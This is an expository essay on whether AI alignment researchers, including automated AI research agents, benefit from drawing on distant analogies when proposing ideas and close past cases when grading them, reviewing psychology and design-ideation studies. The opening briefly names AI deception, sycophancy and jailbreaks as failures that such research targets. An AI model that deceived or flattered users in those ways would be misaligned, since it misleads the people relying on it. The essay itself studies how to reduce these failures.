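# Near and far analogies in AI-assisted alignment research: proposing ideas and grading them

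## Near and far analogies, and the difference between proposing and judging

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their builders and users intend. Much of it concerns particular failures. A language model may deceive its users, flatter them (sycophancy), or comply with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts all three among the common alignment failures. A researcher working on one of them typically proposes a change to the model's training, tries it, and measures whether the failure has become rarer.

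AI systems now do some of this work. An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments with little human direction. Anthropic runs several in parallel, each in its own isolated computing environment, and they share findings and code. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AARs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect safety scores on ten failures. AARs can produce far more ideas than anyone could test, so it matters where the ideas come from and how the system picks among them. One possible policy, which can be called the two-part rule, is to look to distant fields when proposing ideas and to closely similar past cases when judging them.

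How much the judging matters depends on the problem. On an outcome-gradable problem, a test fixed in advance measures success. Anthropic gave its AARs a problem of this kind, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers, and a score of 1 means that the student does as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Anthropic points out that most of today's alignment research offers no such test. On a hard-to-supervise problem, people have to judge success, and their judgment may be wrong. For example, they may have to decide whether a written argument that a model has no hidden aims holds up. A grader is a person or model that scores proposals before anyone knows their results. A poor grader wastes experiments on an outcome-gradable problem, but those experiments then expose the mistake.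 On a hard-to-supervise problem, there may be no later result that exposes it.

### What an analogy carries across

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave "analogy" a narrower meaning than its everyday one, which covers more or less any likeness. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) describes knowledge of a subject as a network of objects, attributes and relations. The sun is an object. "Yellow" is an attribute, because it applies to one object at a time, and "revolves around" is a relation, because it takes two. Higher-order relations connect relations to each other, as "causes" does in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve."

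An analogy applies what is known about one case, the source, to another, the target. When people compare the atom to the solar system, they pair the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. They then carry over the relations between the objects, so "the planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus". They don't carry over the objects' attributes, such as the sun's yellow color.

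This is because an attribute describes a particular object, which the analogy replaces with a different one, while a relation describes a role that another object can fill. Gentner illustrates this by comparing a battery to a reservoir. The point of the comparison is that both store potential energy and release it to provide power, so it doesn't matter whether they have the same shape.

Not every relation carries over, either. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Gentner attributes this to "systematicity", a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass is connected to attraction, distance and motion. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. The gravitational force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/R², and the electrical force between two charges has the same form, F =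 kq₁q₂/R². In both systems a body's acceleration is the force divided by its mass, so the lighter body moves more, regardless of temperature.

An analogy becomes useful for research when the source contains something, connected to the shared system, that nobody has yet looked for in the target. People can then guess that the target has it too. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) treats checking such guesses as a separate stage, so every analogy involves proposing and judging on a small scale. An inference has to fit the structure of the comparison and agree with what people already know about the target, and it should also serve the purpose at hand.

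### Near and far

Cases that share relations can differ in how much else they share. Another star with planets resembles the solar system in both objects and relations, while the atom resembles it only in relations. Gentner treats the difference as one of degree. *On the Benefits and Pitfalls of Analogies for Innovative Design*, an engineering paper by Chan, Fu and colleagues, uses the same kind of scale, from near sources in the same or a very similar problem domain to far sources in a different domain with few or no surface features in common.

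Suppose a researcher wants a model to stop flattering its users. A near analogy would be a training method that somebody already tried against flattery in another model. A far analogy might come from auditing. A company pays the accountants who check its books, which gives them a reason to report what the company would like to hear, so some countries make companies change auditors every few years. By analogy, developers could rotate the people whose ratings train the model. The weakness of this idea is that developers often collect ratings from many people already, and what flatters one rater probably flatters the next. Records of earlier attempts with varied raters would show how serious that weakness is.

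### Why people miss far sources

The classic evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving*, in which Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave university students the radiation problem. A doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays affect neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines but small groups would not, so he divides his army and sends small groups to converge on the fortress from all sides.

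With a hint that the story might help, 76% of the students who had read it gave a full or partial answer, compared with 8% of those who had read no story. In a later experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones. Eleven of the 12 who got the hint (92%) found the answer, compared with three of the 15 who did not (20%). Two of those three gave partial answers and said they had never considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well, but the students without a hint did not realise it had anything to do with tumours. Without the irrelevant stories, 43% had found the answer before the hint and 76% had found it after.

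According to the usual summary, given in Pedone (2001), about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it with one, and roughly a further 50% solve it once they get the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that students who read the story but got no hint did no better than students who had not read it.

This evidence comes from one puzzle and fairly small groups. Critics have also pointed out that a memory test is an odd setting in which to come across a useful idea. Gentner's 2025 overview describes a study by Trench and Minervino that tried to meet this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen. When asked to argue persuasively about a new situation, 70% of participants used the matching film if the situation resembled it on the surface, and 30% did if it did not. People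 who know a field well retrieve purely relational matches more often.

Two less famous results from Gick and Holyoak show that a far source can narrow the search for ideas and can also suggest solutions that the target doesn't allow. Students who had read the general's story offered an average of 1.17 alternative solutions, compared with 2.12 for those who had read no story. In another version of the story, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of ten students who read that version suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, although the problem rules out an operation. Five of ten students who had read no story suggested the same.

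A developer can give a language model part of the help that the hint gave the students, either by putting the far source in the prompt or by instructing the model to search distant fields. But the model has its whole training data to search, whereas the students with the hint had at most three stories to check.

Finding a match and trusting it also seem to depend on different kinds of similarity. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, had 30 students read a set of stories and, about a week later, read new ones and write down any old story that came to mind. In one original, a hawk gives a hunter feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A surface match kept a bird and a hunter but changed the plot, so that the hunter kills the bird with an arrow that carries her own feathers. An analogy kept the plot but replaced the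 hawk and hunter with two countries and the feathers with computers. Students recalled the original 78% of the time after reading a surface match and 44% of the time after reading an analogy. They then rated how well conclusions from one story would hold in the other, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave surface matches 2.80 and analogies 4.40 on average.

This result supports the idea that retrieval and evaluation differ, but not the stronger two-part rule. The students judged whether two stories matched, whereas a grader has to judge whether a proposal will work. If anything, the result counts against the rule, because the students trusted the far matches more. The ratings may have favored far matches partly because the instructions warned against superficial resemblance, and Gentner and colleagues reworded the instructions for their next experiment.

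### Four ways to measure distance

Testing the rule requires a measure of how far a source is from its target. The simplest method is to have experts sort sources into domains. In the study by Chan, Fu and colleagues, two engineering professors classed a patent as near if the device was directly for generating electricity and far if it was not. An ocean-wave generator was near, and a floor that protects a building's contents from earthquakes was far. This sorting is easy to understand, but it yields only two categories, and the result depends on where the experts draw the boundary.

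A topic model puts distance on a continuous scale. It is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of these topics. Chan, Dow and Schunn, in *Do The Best Design Ideas (Really) Come From Conceptually Distant Sources*, built one with 400 topics from 6,910 documents on OpenIDEO, an online design platform. They compared documents by the cosine of the angle between their lists of topic weights:

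cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when two documents cover the same topics in the same proportions and 0 when they share no topics, so a lower result means a greater distance.

Suppose there are only three topics: model training, approval and accounting. A description of the flattery problem has weights (0.6, 0.4, 0), an article on auditors has (0, 0.2, 0.8), and a paper on making model training cheaper has (0.9, 0, 0.1). For the problem and the auditing article, the products sum to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The lengths of the two lists are 0.72 and 0.82, so the cosine is 0.08 / (0.72 × 0.82), or about 0.13. For the problem and the paper on cheaper training, the cosine is 0.54 / (0.72 × 0.91), or about 0.83.

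The paper on cheaper training therefore counts as near, though it has no bearing on flattery. The auditing article reasonably counts as far, but a cookery book would score even lower. A low cosine doesn't distinguish a far analogy from an irrelevant text, because the calculation doesn't measure who depends on whose approval.

Embedding distance usually applies the same arithmetic to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text's meaning. This catches synonyms and paraphrases that a topic model may miss. It is less clear whether it catches relations. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) criticises language-processing research for relying heavily on similarity between the things a text mentions.

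The remaining option is to ask a language model for a rating. An advantage over cosine similarity is that we can ask directly about shared relations, but the rating is only as good as the model's understanding of relations. Gentner's overview reports a dispute over how well GPT-3 and GPT-4 understood them. Both models did worse than people on analogy problems unlike those in their training data, but they are several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models. Current models' ratings would still need checking against human judgments of relational likeness.

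Even measures that track topics agree only loosely. On OpenIDEO, the topic model's scores correlated at 0.51 with the average ratings of five people and at 0.50 with a sorting into same-domain and different-domain sources. A correlation of that size means one measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The five raters were told to judge "topical overlap" and to ignore how useful a source might be. So "far" can mean rather different things in different studies.

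### Three claims that can fail separately

The two-part rule combines three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

One claim is that far sources improve proposals. This would be doubtful if people or models working from far sources produced ideas no better than those produced from near sources or from none. Novelty is not enough to support the claim, since a new idea can be impossible to carry out. Even if far sources lowered the average quality of ideas, a laboratory that tests only the best two out of fifty might accept that in return for a better top two, provided that its grader can identify them.

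That proviso leads to the claim that near cases improve judgments. The natural measure is grader accuracy, ρ, the correlation between a grader's scores and the true quality of the ideas. If ρ is no higher when graders see near cases than when they see unrelated cases or none, the claim fails. It would fail in a more troublesome way if near cases raised accuracy on routine proposals but lowered it on unusual ones, because far sources are meant to supply unusual proposals. On hard-to-supervise problems, the recorded verdicts on past cases may also be wrong, and a grader who relies on them will repeat the error.

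Finally, the rule assumes that proposing and judging need different material, which could be false even if the other two claims are true. Near cases might help a proposer as much as far sources do, or a far source might alert a grader to a flaw that no near case would reveal. A single mixed collection would then serve both steps. A direct test would give the proposer either near or far sources and the grader either near or far cases, then compare how the selected ideas turn out in all four combinations. If the same material worked best at both steps, there would be no reason to use different material for each.

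## Engineering students shown near and far patents

The claim that far sources improve proposals is fairly easy to test on people. An experimenter can give everyone the same problem, show some of them near examples and others far ones, and score their ideas. Engineering researchers have run this experiment several times, usually on students, with conflicting results.

### One problem and eight patents

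Chan and colleagues asked 153 students at two American universities, most of them mechanical engineering undergraduates, to design a cheap, portable device that collects energy from human motion, for use in poor rural communities. The problem had no accepted solution that the students could recall. They worked in three phases of ten minutes each. In the first, everyone wrote down or sketched ideas without help. Most students then received two patents and noted any ideas these prompted, while a control group of 24 continued without patents. In the last phase, everyone went back to producing ideas. The researchers gave out the patents after the first phase because earlier studies had found that examples help most once people have started on a problem.

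The patents varied in distance and in how common their devices were. A device counted as common if the students had probably come across it in their courses or daily life.

| | Near (generates electricity) | Far (has another purpose) |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Waterwheel generator; geothermal energy recovery | Pendulum-clock escapement; induction-loop vehicle detector |
| Uncommon | Ocean-wave generator; freeway power generator | Accelerometer; earthquake isolation floor |

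Each student saw the two patents from one cell of this table, either as drawings or as text. The engineering professors who chose the patents also wanted all eight to be applicable to the problem, so the far ones were not chosen at random.

The students produced 1,321 ideas. Raters removed those that didn't generate electricity or didn't run mainly on human motion, which left 1,066. The novelty score measured how rare an idea's parts were among the ideas from the first phase, before anyone had seen a patent:

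novelty = (T − C) / T

T is the total number of solutions the students gave to one part of the problem, such as how a person's movement gets into the device, and C is the number of those of the same type. If 40 out of 100 solutions used foot pedals, foot pedals would score 0.6, and a method nobody had thought of would score 1. Two engineering students rated the quality of each idea from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, including cost, portability and energy output.

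Chan and colleagues give the differences between groups as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. Students who saw far patents produced ideas that were more novel on average than those of students who saw near patents (d = 0.56), and their most novel ideas were also more novel, by the same margin. They produced about one fewer idea each (d = −0.30). Distance had no detectable effect on average quality or on the quality of a student's best idea, but quality varied more among the ideas of a student who saw far patents than among those of a student who saw near patents (d = 0.64) or none (d = 0.78).

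The ideas of the control group, which saw no patents, fell between those of the near and far groups in novelty. Students shown far patents did not produce significantly more novel ideas than the control group, so part of the gap between near and far may come from near patents making ideas more ordinary, rather than from far patents making them more novel. Only students shown far patents that were also uncommon had significantly more novel ideas than the control group. The difference was large (d = 1.14 for average novelty), but it comes from just two devices, the accelerometer and the earthquake floor.

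How common a patent was mattered about as much as how distant it was. Uncommon patents led to more ideas than common ones, and the ideas were more novel (d = 0.61). Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and likewise found that examples improved novelty and quality more when they were few and uncommon. If this carries over to language models, telling a model to look at distant fields may help little when it keeps returning to common examples such as evolution and the immune system.

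The drop in the number of ideas disappeared when Chan and colleagues counted only ideas from the last ten minutes, which suggests that the students had spent the earlier time working out how a clock or a floor related to their problem. This effort seems to have influenced their designs, which used features of the far patents more than features of the near ones (d = 0.60). The drop probably matters less for AI, because a language model also has to work out the connection but can easily produce another idea afterwards.

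*On the Effective Use of Design-by-Analogy* (Chan, Fu and colleagues, 2011), a conference paper on the same experiment, comes close to the two-part rule. It suggests that designers might use far analogies early, when they want novelty and a broad search, and then switch to near ones to narrow the search to workable solutions. The paper calls this speculative, and nobody in the experiment made such a switch. Narrowing a search with near analogies is different from grading finished proposals against near cases, although both may well rely on the same knowledge of what has worked before.

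### The same problem with different patents

Two years later, several of the same researchers got nearly the opposite result. In *The Meaning of “Near” and “Far”*, Fu, Chan and colleagues (2013) gave the energy problem to 72 students at the University of Texas at Austin and analysed the work of 70. The students produced ideas for ten minutes. The near and far groups then had five minutes to read three patents each, while a control group kept working. All the students then produced ideas for another 15 minutes.

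This time software measured the distance. Fu and colleagues drew 45 mechanical patents at random and compared their full texts by latent semantic analysis. This method counts how often each word occurs in each document, gives more weight to the more informative words, and compares the resulting lists of numbers by their cosine. A second program then sorted the patents into connected clusters. It tried eight forms of arrangement, including a chain, a ring and a tree, and scored each candidate by

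P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

where D is the table of similarities, F is a form and S is a particular arrangement of that form. P(D | S) is high when neighbouring patents resemble each other, P(S | F) favors arrangements with few clusters, and P(F) is the same for all eight forms. The winner was a hierarchy. Fu and colleagues located the design problem at the cluster whose text was most similar to it and counted steps from there. Near patents were at most one step away and far patents were three.

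The most novel ideas from students shown far patents were less novel than those from students shown near patents (d = −0.82) and from the control group (d = −0.91). The far group's best ideas were also of lower quality than the near group's (d = −0.76). The control group's best ideas fell between the two in quality, but its differences from both groups were not statistically significant.

Fu and colleagues describe the two experiments as contradictory on both novelty and quality. The results do conflict on novelty, but they conflict less on quality, because the far patents in the 2011 experiment raised only the spread of quality, not the average or the best. The second experiment can't confirm or contradict the result on spread, because its raters scored only each student's best idea from each phase.

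### How a far patent can be near

To check whether "far" had meant the same thing in both studies, Fu and colleagues added the eight patents from 2011 to their map of 45. They then added another 100 random patents to see whether the result changed. The table gives the average number of steps from the design problem.

| Patents | Map of 53 patents | Map of 153 patents |
|---|---|---|
| Near, 2011 | 0 | 0.5 |
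| Far, 2011 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Near, 2013 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Far, 2013 | 2.8 | 6 |

On both maps, the far patents of the first experiment (2011) are closer to the problem than the near patents of the second (2013), because of how the researchers found them. In the first, they searched for physical principles such as induction and potential energy, and the professors then kept the applicable patents. Even the earthquake floor, a far patent, deals with motion. The near patents in the second were only the nearest in a small random sample, which was unlikely to contain much of use to someone designing an energy harvester.

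When the groups are ordered by distance, the two in the middle are the ones that did better in their own experiments. Fu and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot", which Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014) describe as an inverted U. A source that is too close adds little the designer wouldn't have thought of anyway, and one that is too remote offers nothing the designer can apply.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from combining two experiments that used different students, different numbers of patents and different reading times, and neither compared a middle distance with both extremes. On the larger map, a few of the far patents from 2013 were closer to the problem than some of the near ones. Fu and colleagues expect the best distance to vary with the problem and the collection of patents, so a developer can't take a number of steps from their map and use it elsewhere.

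Another, simpler explanation for the poor results in 2013 is that the far patents were irrelevant to the problem. A low cosine can also mean that a text is irrelevant, so a random mechanical patent three steps away may share no useful relation with the problem. The students in the far group rated their patents as less relevant than the near group rated theirs (d = −0.64). If the patents were irrelevant, the experiment is evidence against random inspiration, which some books on innovation recommend, but it provides little evidence about far sources chosen for their shared relations.

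*Testing ideation performance on a large set of designers* reports a later experiment that compared three distances directly. In it, 84 engineering postgraduates in China worked in 28 teams on the next generation of robot vacuum cleaners. Near sources, such as a household device that collects dust by static electricity, shared both a function and a setting with the robot. Middle sources, such as a windscreen wiper, shared only a function, and far sources, such as a magnetic separator used in mining, shared neither. Near sources gave the best results on both novelty and quality, which is evidence against a middle distance being best. Middle sources were about as good as no sources for novelty, and far sources led to lower quality than no sources did.

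This result counts against the middle-distance proposal, though not decisively, because each condition had only seven teams and nobody knows where a windscreen wiper would fall on a map like Fu's. It also conflicts with *Does Analogical Distance Affect Performance of Ideation?* (Srinivasan, Song and colleagues, 2018), which studied 105 student designers and found that more distant patents were associated with higher novelty and lower quality.

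The four experiments had mixed results on whether far sources make ideas more novel. None found that far sources raised average quality, and three found that they lowered it. Designers on OpenIDEO, who chose their own sources, also tended to do better with near ones.

### Why a wider spread can pay

Low average quality matters less to a laboratory that carries out only the ideas it judges best. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue that the quality of the best ideas a group identifies depends on the average quality of its ideas, how many it has, how much they vary, and how well the group can tell good from bad.

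A short formula puts the four together. Suppose the true quality of ideas from some source follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A grader scores n of these ideas and picks the one with the highest score. We can rescale the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call a rescaled score z. If scores and quality are jointly normal and the grader's accuracy is ρ, an idea with score z has an expected quality of

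μ + ρσz

With a perfect grader (ρ = 1), an idea that scores one standard deviation above average is one standard deviation better than average. With ρ = 0.5, we should expect it to be only half a standard deviation better, because the rest of the high score is error. With ρ = 0, the score gives no information about the idea's quality.

The idea that the grader picks has the highest of n scores. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The expected quality of the chosen idea is then

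μ + ρσm

The spread σ is always multiplied by ρ and m, so a wide spread doesn't help a laboratory that can't recognise its good ideas, and it helps very little if the laboratory has only a few ideas to choose from.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ideas from near sources have a mean quality of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Ideas from far sources are worse on average, with a mean of 4.5, but they have a standard deviation of 1.5. Far sources give the better chosen idea if

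4.5 + 1.5ρm > 5 + ρm

which simplifies to ρm > 1, or ρ > 1/m. With 10 ideas the grader's accuracy has to exceed about 0.65, and with 100 ideas about 0.40. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen idea at three levels of accuracy.

| Grader accuracy | Near, 10 ideas | Far, 10 ideas | Near, 100 ideas | Far, 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.46 | 5.19 | 5.75 | 5.63 |
| 0.5 | 5.77 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 6.38 |
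| 0.8 | 6.23 | 6.35 | 7.01 | 7.51 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, near sources are better for a laboratory with 10 ideas and far sources for one with 100. An AI system can easily produce 100 ideas, so its choice of sources depends heavily on ρ, which researchers have begun to measure for language models that grade proposals. On an outcome-gradable problem, a laboratory that can test every idea has in effect a grader with ρ close to 1, provided the test measures what it should. On a hard-to-supervise problem, ρ may be low, and nobody may know how low. In this example, that would be a reason to stay with near sources even when proposing ideas.

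The numbers in a real case could be quite different. In general, far sources are the better choice if ρm is greater than the gap in means divided by the gap in standard deviations. The 2011 experiment found no gap in means and a wider spread for far patents. Taken at face value, these results favor far patents for any grader who does better than chance.

The students' best ideas may have been no better with far patents because each student had few ideas, and the far group had about one fewer. If quality is normally distributed, the best of six ideas is expected to be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the best of five 1.16, so a student with five ideas would need a spread about 9% wider to expect an equally good best idea. We can't tell how much wider the far group's spread was, because d compares the difference in spread with the variation among students and doesn't give the ratio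 of the two spreads. Many of the ideas were also too sketchy for the raters to judge their feasibility. Chan and colleagues did find that students whose ideas varied more in quality tended to have better best ideas, but that is partly because one excellent idea raises both figures.

The formula also makes assumptions that may not hold in practice. It uses a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, so it treats very good ideas as being as common as very bad ones. A far source could widen the spread mostly at the bottom, by adding ideas that can't work at all. The formula also assumes that the ideas are independent. If a model's hundred proposals are mostly variations on ten, m will be closer to 1.54 than to 2.51, and the accuracy that far sources need will rise back towards 0.65.

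The most doubtful assumption is probably that the grader is equally accurate on both kinds of idea. Proposals from far sources are more likely to be unlike anything the grader has seen. With 100 ideas from each source and a grader accuracy of 0.6 on near ideas, far sources do better only if the grader's accuracy on far ideas is above about 0.53. A fairly small drop in accuracy on unfamiliar proposals would therefore cancel the benefit of the wider spread.

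## Designers citing near and far sources on OpenIDEO

The students in the patent experiments had only minutes to use patents that somebody else had picked. Designers may need longer to use far sources, because they have to work out which relations carry over, and many far sources turn out to be no use. On OpenIDEO, Chan and colleagues studied people who worked for weeks and chose their own sources.

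The design firm IDEO runs challenges on OpenIDEO with outside sponsors. One challenge was about managing electronic waste, and another was about making elections accessible to everyone. For up to four weeks, contributors post "inspirations", such as descriptions of similar problems that people have solved elsewhere. They then have two to six weeks to post "concepts", which are proposed solutions of about 150 words, and the site prompts them to cite the inspirations they built on. A panel of sponsors and OpenIDEO designers shortlists the concepts it finds most promising.

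The data cover 2,341 concepts from 12 challenges. The panel shortlisted 110 of the 707 concepts that cited at least one inspiration (16%) and 131 of the 1,634 that cited none (8%).

### Distance in standard deviations

Chan and colleagues used the topic model described earlier to measure each inspiration's distance from the text of its challenge. In the electronic-waste challenge, an existing scheme for recycling materials had a cosine of 0.64, near the top of the range, while an observation about the emotional value people give to their relationships and possessions had one of 0.01, near the bottom.

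The researcher chooses the number of topics. Chan and colleagues tried ten settings between 12 and 700, ran the program 50 times at each, and kept the 400-topic run that agreed best with human ratings. Because they picked the run this way, its correlation of 0.51 with the raters' average is probably a little inflated. The highest correlation between any two of the five raters was 0.48, but an average of five people's ratings is less noisy than one person's and so easier to match. The choice of run doesn't seem to have determined the result, since all 100 runs in a later check, with 200 to 600 topics, gave an effect in the same direction.

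Some challenge texts were longer or more specific than others, which shifted every cosine in the challenge. To correct for this, Chan and colleagues expressed distance in standard deviations from the challenge's average:

distance = (average cosine in the challenge − cosine of the inspiration) / standard deviation

Across the whole collection, cosines averaged 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.18. In a challenge with the same mean and standard deviation, an inspiration with a cosine of 0.03 would have a distance of 1, and one with a cosine of 0.39 would have a distance of −1. A concept that cited both would have a mean distance of 0 and a maximum distance of 1.

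### Near sources did better

Chan and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much the logarithm of the odds of reaching the shortlist changes with each unit of distance. The odds are the probability of reaching the shortlist divided by the probability of missing it. They controlled for differences between authors and between challenges, the number of comments a concept received, and the number of shortlisted concepts it built on. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a concept that starts with a 16% chance.

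| One more unit of | Change in log-odds (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by | New chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | −0.33 (−0.60 to −0.06) | 0.72 | 12.0% (9.5% to 15.2%) |
| Mean distance | −0.40 (−0.71 to −0.09) | 0.67 | 11.3% (8.6% to 14.8%) |

Each one-unit increase in mean distance multiplies the odds by e^−0.40, or about 0.67, which cuts them by about a third. A 16% chance corresponds to odds of 0.16 / 0.84, or about 0.19. Multiplying those odds by 0.67 gives about 0.128, which corresponds to a chance of 0.128 / 1.128, or about 11%.

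The intervals range from a very small effect to one that nearly halves the chance. The raw correlations with distance are also weak. Mean distance correlated with reaching the shortlist at −0.10, and maximum distance at −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The number of comments correlated more strongly, at 0.33.

Even taken at face value, the estimates suggest that near sources helped and the farthest ones made little difference, not that far sources did harm. With an average number of comments, a concept that cited no inspirations had about a 9% chance, and the estimated chance for concepts that cited sources falls towards that figure as the sources get farther away.

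This makes it harder to believe that a middle distance is best. Chan and colleagues think their range stops short of the farthest patents in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. If they are right and a middle distance is best, chances should have risen over at least part of the range as sources moved away from the problem, but the estimated trend was downward.

The effect hardly varied between the 12 challenges, which Chan and colleagues see as support for it. But each challenge had only 3 to 13 shortlisted concepts with cited sources, and the regression pulls estimates based on so little data towards the overall average. The estimates would therefore look alike even if the effect differed somewhat between challenges.

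### Other explanations

Contributors who chose near sources may have differed from the rest in other ways. One contributor to a challenge about recruiting bone-marrow donors was a medical professional, and someone with that background might well cite inspirations about donation and also write a better concept. The regression allows for differences between authors, but its estimates of them are based on only about two concepts per author.

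Some near inspirations gave facts about the problem rather than analogies, such as who it affects and what constraints a solution has to meet. Contributors who cited these may have done well because they understood the problem better. That would be a good reason to give a proposer background reading, but weak evidence about whether the proposer should draw analogies from near or far.

Controlling for comments could hide a benefit of far sources. If a far source attracted comments and the comments improved the concept, the regression would count the improvement as an effect of the comments. Any benefit hidden this way can't be large, though, because distance and comments were almost unrelated (correlations of 0.07 for maximum distance and 0.02 for mean distance).

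Some contributors may have cited sources they hadn't really used, to make a concept look better or to get attention. Chan (2014) considers this possibility in *The Impact of Sources of Inspiration on the Genesis of Innovative Ideas*, the dissertation that contains this study, and responds with examples of contributors who explained what they had taken from a source. One proposed a brand for products made from electronic waste, building on an inspiration modelled on the "Intel Inside" advertising campaign. Another had read that people in Germany could drop off batteries at places they already visited, and proposed recycling booths at farmers' markets. We can't tell from two chosen examples how common such careful use was, and nobody knows which sources contributors used but forgot to cite.

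However, the OpenIDEO citations are less open to one objection to the experiment by Fu and colleagues, that its far patents may simply have been irrelevant. OpenIDEO contributors had apparently found some use for each source they cited, so irrelevance is a less likely explanation for the far sources' poor results.

### Did distance affect the ideas or the judges?

The panel acted as a grader, and it could have misjudged the concepts' quality. Each concept's page lists its sources, and the sponsors had spent a long time studying existing approaches, so concepts built on familiar sources may have looked sounder to them without being better.

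Chan and Schunn (2015), in *The importance of iteration in creative conceptual combination*, compared the panel's choices with ratings from outside experts. About four experts rated each of 318 concepts from five challenges for novelty, impact and feasibility. Impact ratings predicted the panel's choices (coefficient 0.51, p = 0.02). The evidence for feasibility was weaker (0.33, p = 0.07), and novelty ratings did not clearly predict the choices (0.11, p = 0.63). Chan and Schunn take this as reassurance that the panel was not biased against novel concepts.

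This is only partly reassuring. The estimate is so uncertain that the panel could have mildly penalized novelty or mildly rewarded it. The outside experts could also have shared the panel's preferences. And if the panel gave novelty little weight, the shortlist mostly reflected impact and feasibility, so the study can't rule out that far sources made concepts more novel. Chan and colleagues reply that novelty alone doesn't make an idea creative, which is fair, but a laboratory may want to know about novelty and creativity separately.

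A yes-or-no outcome also doesn't show how good the best concepts were. In the invented figures used earlier to explain selection, far ideas are worse on average but more varied. A panel that shortlisted every idea with a quality above 6 would accept 16% of each kind, so there would be no difference in the study's results, even though 4.8% of the far ideas would be above 7, compared with 2.3% of the near ones. Chan acknowledges in the dissertation that far sources could produce a few exceptional ideas that the shortlist doesn't reveal, and says that finding out would require finer ratings of novelty and quality.

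### Sources of sources

Far sources might also need several rounds of work before they help. Chan and Schunn tested a version of this idea on the same data, but they measured how different a concept's sources were from one another, not how far the sources were from the problem. Among 456 concepts that cited at least two inspirations, this diversity had no detectable effect.

A concept also builds indirectly on whatever its sources cited. Chan and Schunn traced these indirect sources back as far as the fourth level for 522 concepts. The estimated chance of reaching the shortlist rose from 13% at a typical level of diversity among indirect sources to 19% at a clearly higher level. The 95% interval for this effect just includes zero (p = 0.07). The estimate was positive in all 12 challenges, but these estimates were pulled towards a common average, so they are not 12 independent confirmations.

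The result fits the idea that diverse material first yields rough ideas, which people then turn into good ones. It doesn't show that far sources themselves help, because in Chan's dissertation the distance of indirect sources from the problem still had a negative effect on average, although a much smaller one than for direct sources.

### A design team at work

*The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation* (Chan and Schunn, 2014) examines what happens in the minutes after somebody suggests a far analogy, which a shortlist can't show. It analyses recordings of ten professionals designing a hand-held thermal printer for children. The recordings cover two meetings, each a little over an hour and a half long.

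The team made 144 analogies, and 84% of them were far, with sources that had nothing to do with printing or graphics. Two engineering students rated how differently pairs of concepts worked, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (radically different). If far analogies produce leaps, the concepts that follow them should differ more from the concepts before them.

Concepts differed less from the one just before them when they came within ten lines of transcript after a far analogy. Their average difference was 2.6, compared with 3.3 for concepts with no recent far analogy (d = −0.50). This gap disappeared when Chan and Schunn compared each concept with the most similar of the previous five.

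The team wanted to protect the print head. The flap on a video cassette suggested a rigid cover that opens, and a garage door then suggested one that rolls up. Both sources are far from printing, but they led to two versions of a retractable cover. An analogy from a distant field can evidently lead to a nearby solution.

The analogies may not have caused this closeness. Concepts that came just before a far analogy also tended to resemble their predecessors, so the team was probably already exploring variations on one idea when somebody thought of the analogy. Most of the analogies also came from the designers' own memories, and someone thinking about covers is likely to remember other covers. Sources from outside the group might have had a different effect.

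The odds that a new concept appeared were about twice as high in a stretch of conversation with a far analogy as in one without. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because Chan and Schunn counted only analogies that the designers used to generate concepts or new functions. The odds were also 88% higher in the stretch after one with a far analogy, which is better evidence. But Chan and Schunn studied only one team and did not measure the quality of the ideas.

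The recordings give people who prompt language models a reason to check what far analogies produce, because a request for ideas from distant fields could return many versions of the same proposal.

### Outsiders who solve problems

Some of the best evidence that distance helps concerns people. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that large companies had opened to outsiders. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies reviewed submissions without knowing who had sent them. The farther a solver's field was from the problem's, the more likely the solver was to win.

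However, scientists chose which problems to attempt. An outsider has little reason to enter unless the problem looks solvable with something they know, so the outsiders who entered were probably an unusually promising group. The result supports inviting many outsiders and letting them choose which problems to attempt, but it doesn't imply that an outsider picked at random would do better than a specialist.

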